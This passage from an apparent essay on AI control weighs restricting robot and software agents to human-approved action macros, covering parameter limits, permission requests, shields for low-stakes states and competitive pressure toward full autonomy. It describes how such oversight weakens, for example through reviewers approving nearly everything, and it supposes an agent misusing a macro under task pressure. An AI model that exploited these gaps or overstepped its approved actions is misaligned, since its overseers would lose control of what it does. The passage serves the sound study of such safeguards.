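An approved macro can take parameters, so one macro such as "place the cup at position $x$" can replace a separate macro for every position. If 100 approved macros each replaced a different ten of the top 1,000 on the list, coverage would rise from 53 to 76 percent with the same number of approvals. Each review would take longer, because the tester has to examine each parameter's whole range, including the extremes, and its combinations with other parameters.

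The range also determines how much freedom the agent gets. The tools in the study by Chen and colleagues include commands to move the arm to any pose or set of joint positions. Approving one of these without limits would barely restrict the agent, since it could string together any movement. Limits on speed, force and the region the hand may enter would make the approval meaningful again.

Operators can also allow primitive actions in low-stakes states. A robot might move freely in an empty hall but use only approved macros near people or stairs. If half of the uncovered steps occur in low-stakes states, coverage rises from 76 to 88 percent, and the share of five-step tasks that are fully covered rises from 26 to 53 percent.

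This requires a reliable way to recognize low-stakes states, and an action that is harmless where it begins can cause harm later. The robot might pick up speed in the hall and be unable to stop before the stairs. A shield therefore has to ensure that the robot leaves the low-stakes area only in a state where some approved macro can start. This arrangement suits physical spaces with clear boundaries, but it is less convincing for an agent with internet access, where a single message can have effects far from where the agent sent it.

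When no macro fits, the agent can ask a person. At 76 percent coverage, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would make about 235 requests. Answering them at one minute each would take a person nearly four hours, and the experiments with permission requests suggest that this person would soon approve almost everything. With an exponent of 1.5 and the same 1,000 macros, the agent would make about 17 requests a day, few enough for a person to examine each one properly.

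The agent also has to notice when no approved macro fits. In RAX, for example, when perception or planning fails, the program can stop, report uncertainty and hand control back to the coding agent. In a restricted system, control would go to a person, and the robot would need an approved way to wait. An agent under pressure to finish its task may use an unsuitable macro, such as "push the box" on a fragile vase, so a separate check of the macro's start conditions is safer than the agent's own judgement.

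Macros with bounded parameters seem the best first step, because they raise coverage without changing who controls the agent. Requests to a person are a good supplement once coverage is high. They also leave a record of needs the approved macros don't meet, which helps reviewers decide what to examine next. Free use of primitives should come last, and only behind a tested shield, because it allows behaviour that the approved set was meant to exclude.

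### Competitive pressure

Even a small gap could matter if companies compete on performance. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo explain why developers might build fully autonomous systems despite the risks. Once an AI makes better strategic decisions than people, it can act faster than more closely supervised competitors if it doesn't have to consult anyone. They cite high-frequency trading as an early, limited example, in which programs buy and sell faster than any person could approve the orders.

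An approved set avoids part of this problem because people review the macros in advance. Once a macro is approved, the agent can run it as fast as an unrestricted competitor would. Tallinn and Ngo note that trading programs can carry out only a narrow range of predefined actions, so a system can be fast even with a restricted list. The restricted agent falls behind when it needs a new action, because the competitor can try it immediately.

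Trading also shows why a fixed list doesn't guarantee safety. In the Flash Crash of 2010, simple trading programs got into a feedback loop and sent prices down within minutes. Each program could take only a limited set of actions, but nobody intended their combined effect. Reviewers who approve macros for one agent may miss what happens when thousands of agents run them at the same time.

Evidence on skill libraries indicates that good skills raise performance, so companies have a reason to invest in them even if they care little about safety. But they have no commercial reason to remove primitive actions, because an agent with both a curated library and primitives gets the benefit of the library without losing coverage. Competition may therefore favour the mixed action set, in which case reviewers would do a lot of work without limiting what the agent can do.

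By contrast, Tallinn and Ngo argue that fully autonomous AI is not inevitable. They cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that races are partly self-fulfilling, because developers hurry when they believe others are hurrying. As an alternative, they propose supervised delegation, in which an AI acts flexibly on a person's request but has no lasting goals of its own and remains under continuous evaluation. This is looser than an approved set, because the AI chooses its own actions within the task, but both rest on the idea that a clear boundary justifies some loss of autonomy.

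They also expect safety work to be more cooperative than capabilities work, since a badly behaved AI can harm everyone. Self-driving car companies, for instance, could share their data on crashes and human takeovers without giving up much of their advantage, because it is only a tiny fraction of what they collect. If robot makers similarly shared the test failures and reasons for rejection of common macros, each would have less to review, and the part of the gap due to waiting for review would shrink. Approvals would transfer less easily, because a macro tested on one robot is a new candidate on another.

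Cooperation on slowing down is harder, and Tallinn and Ngo think it would take either a great deal of trust or strong enforcement. A single company that adopts approved-only agents bears the whole burden of the restriction, while the public gets much of the benefit. If a regulator or a large customer required every supplier to use such agents, the companies would compete on how quickly and well they review macros.

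The strength of the pressure will depend on the work. With an approved-only agent, a warehouse operator with repetitive tasks and costly accidents might lose only a few percent of performance and gain predictability. For open-ended work, where demand is spread over thousands of macros and keeps changing, such an agent would probably leave many tasks unfinished. A company would have little reason to accept that unless its competitors had to do the same.
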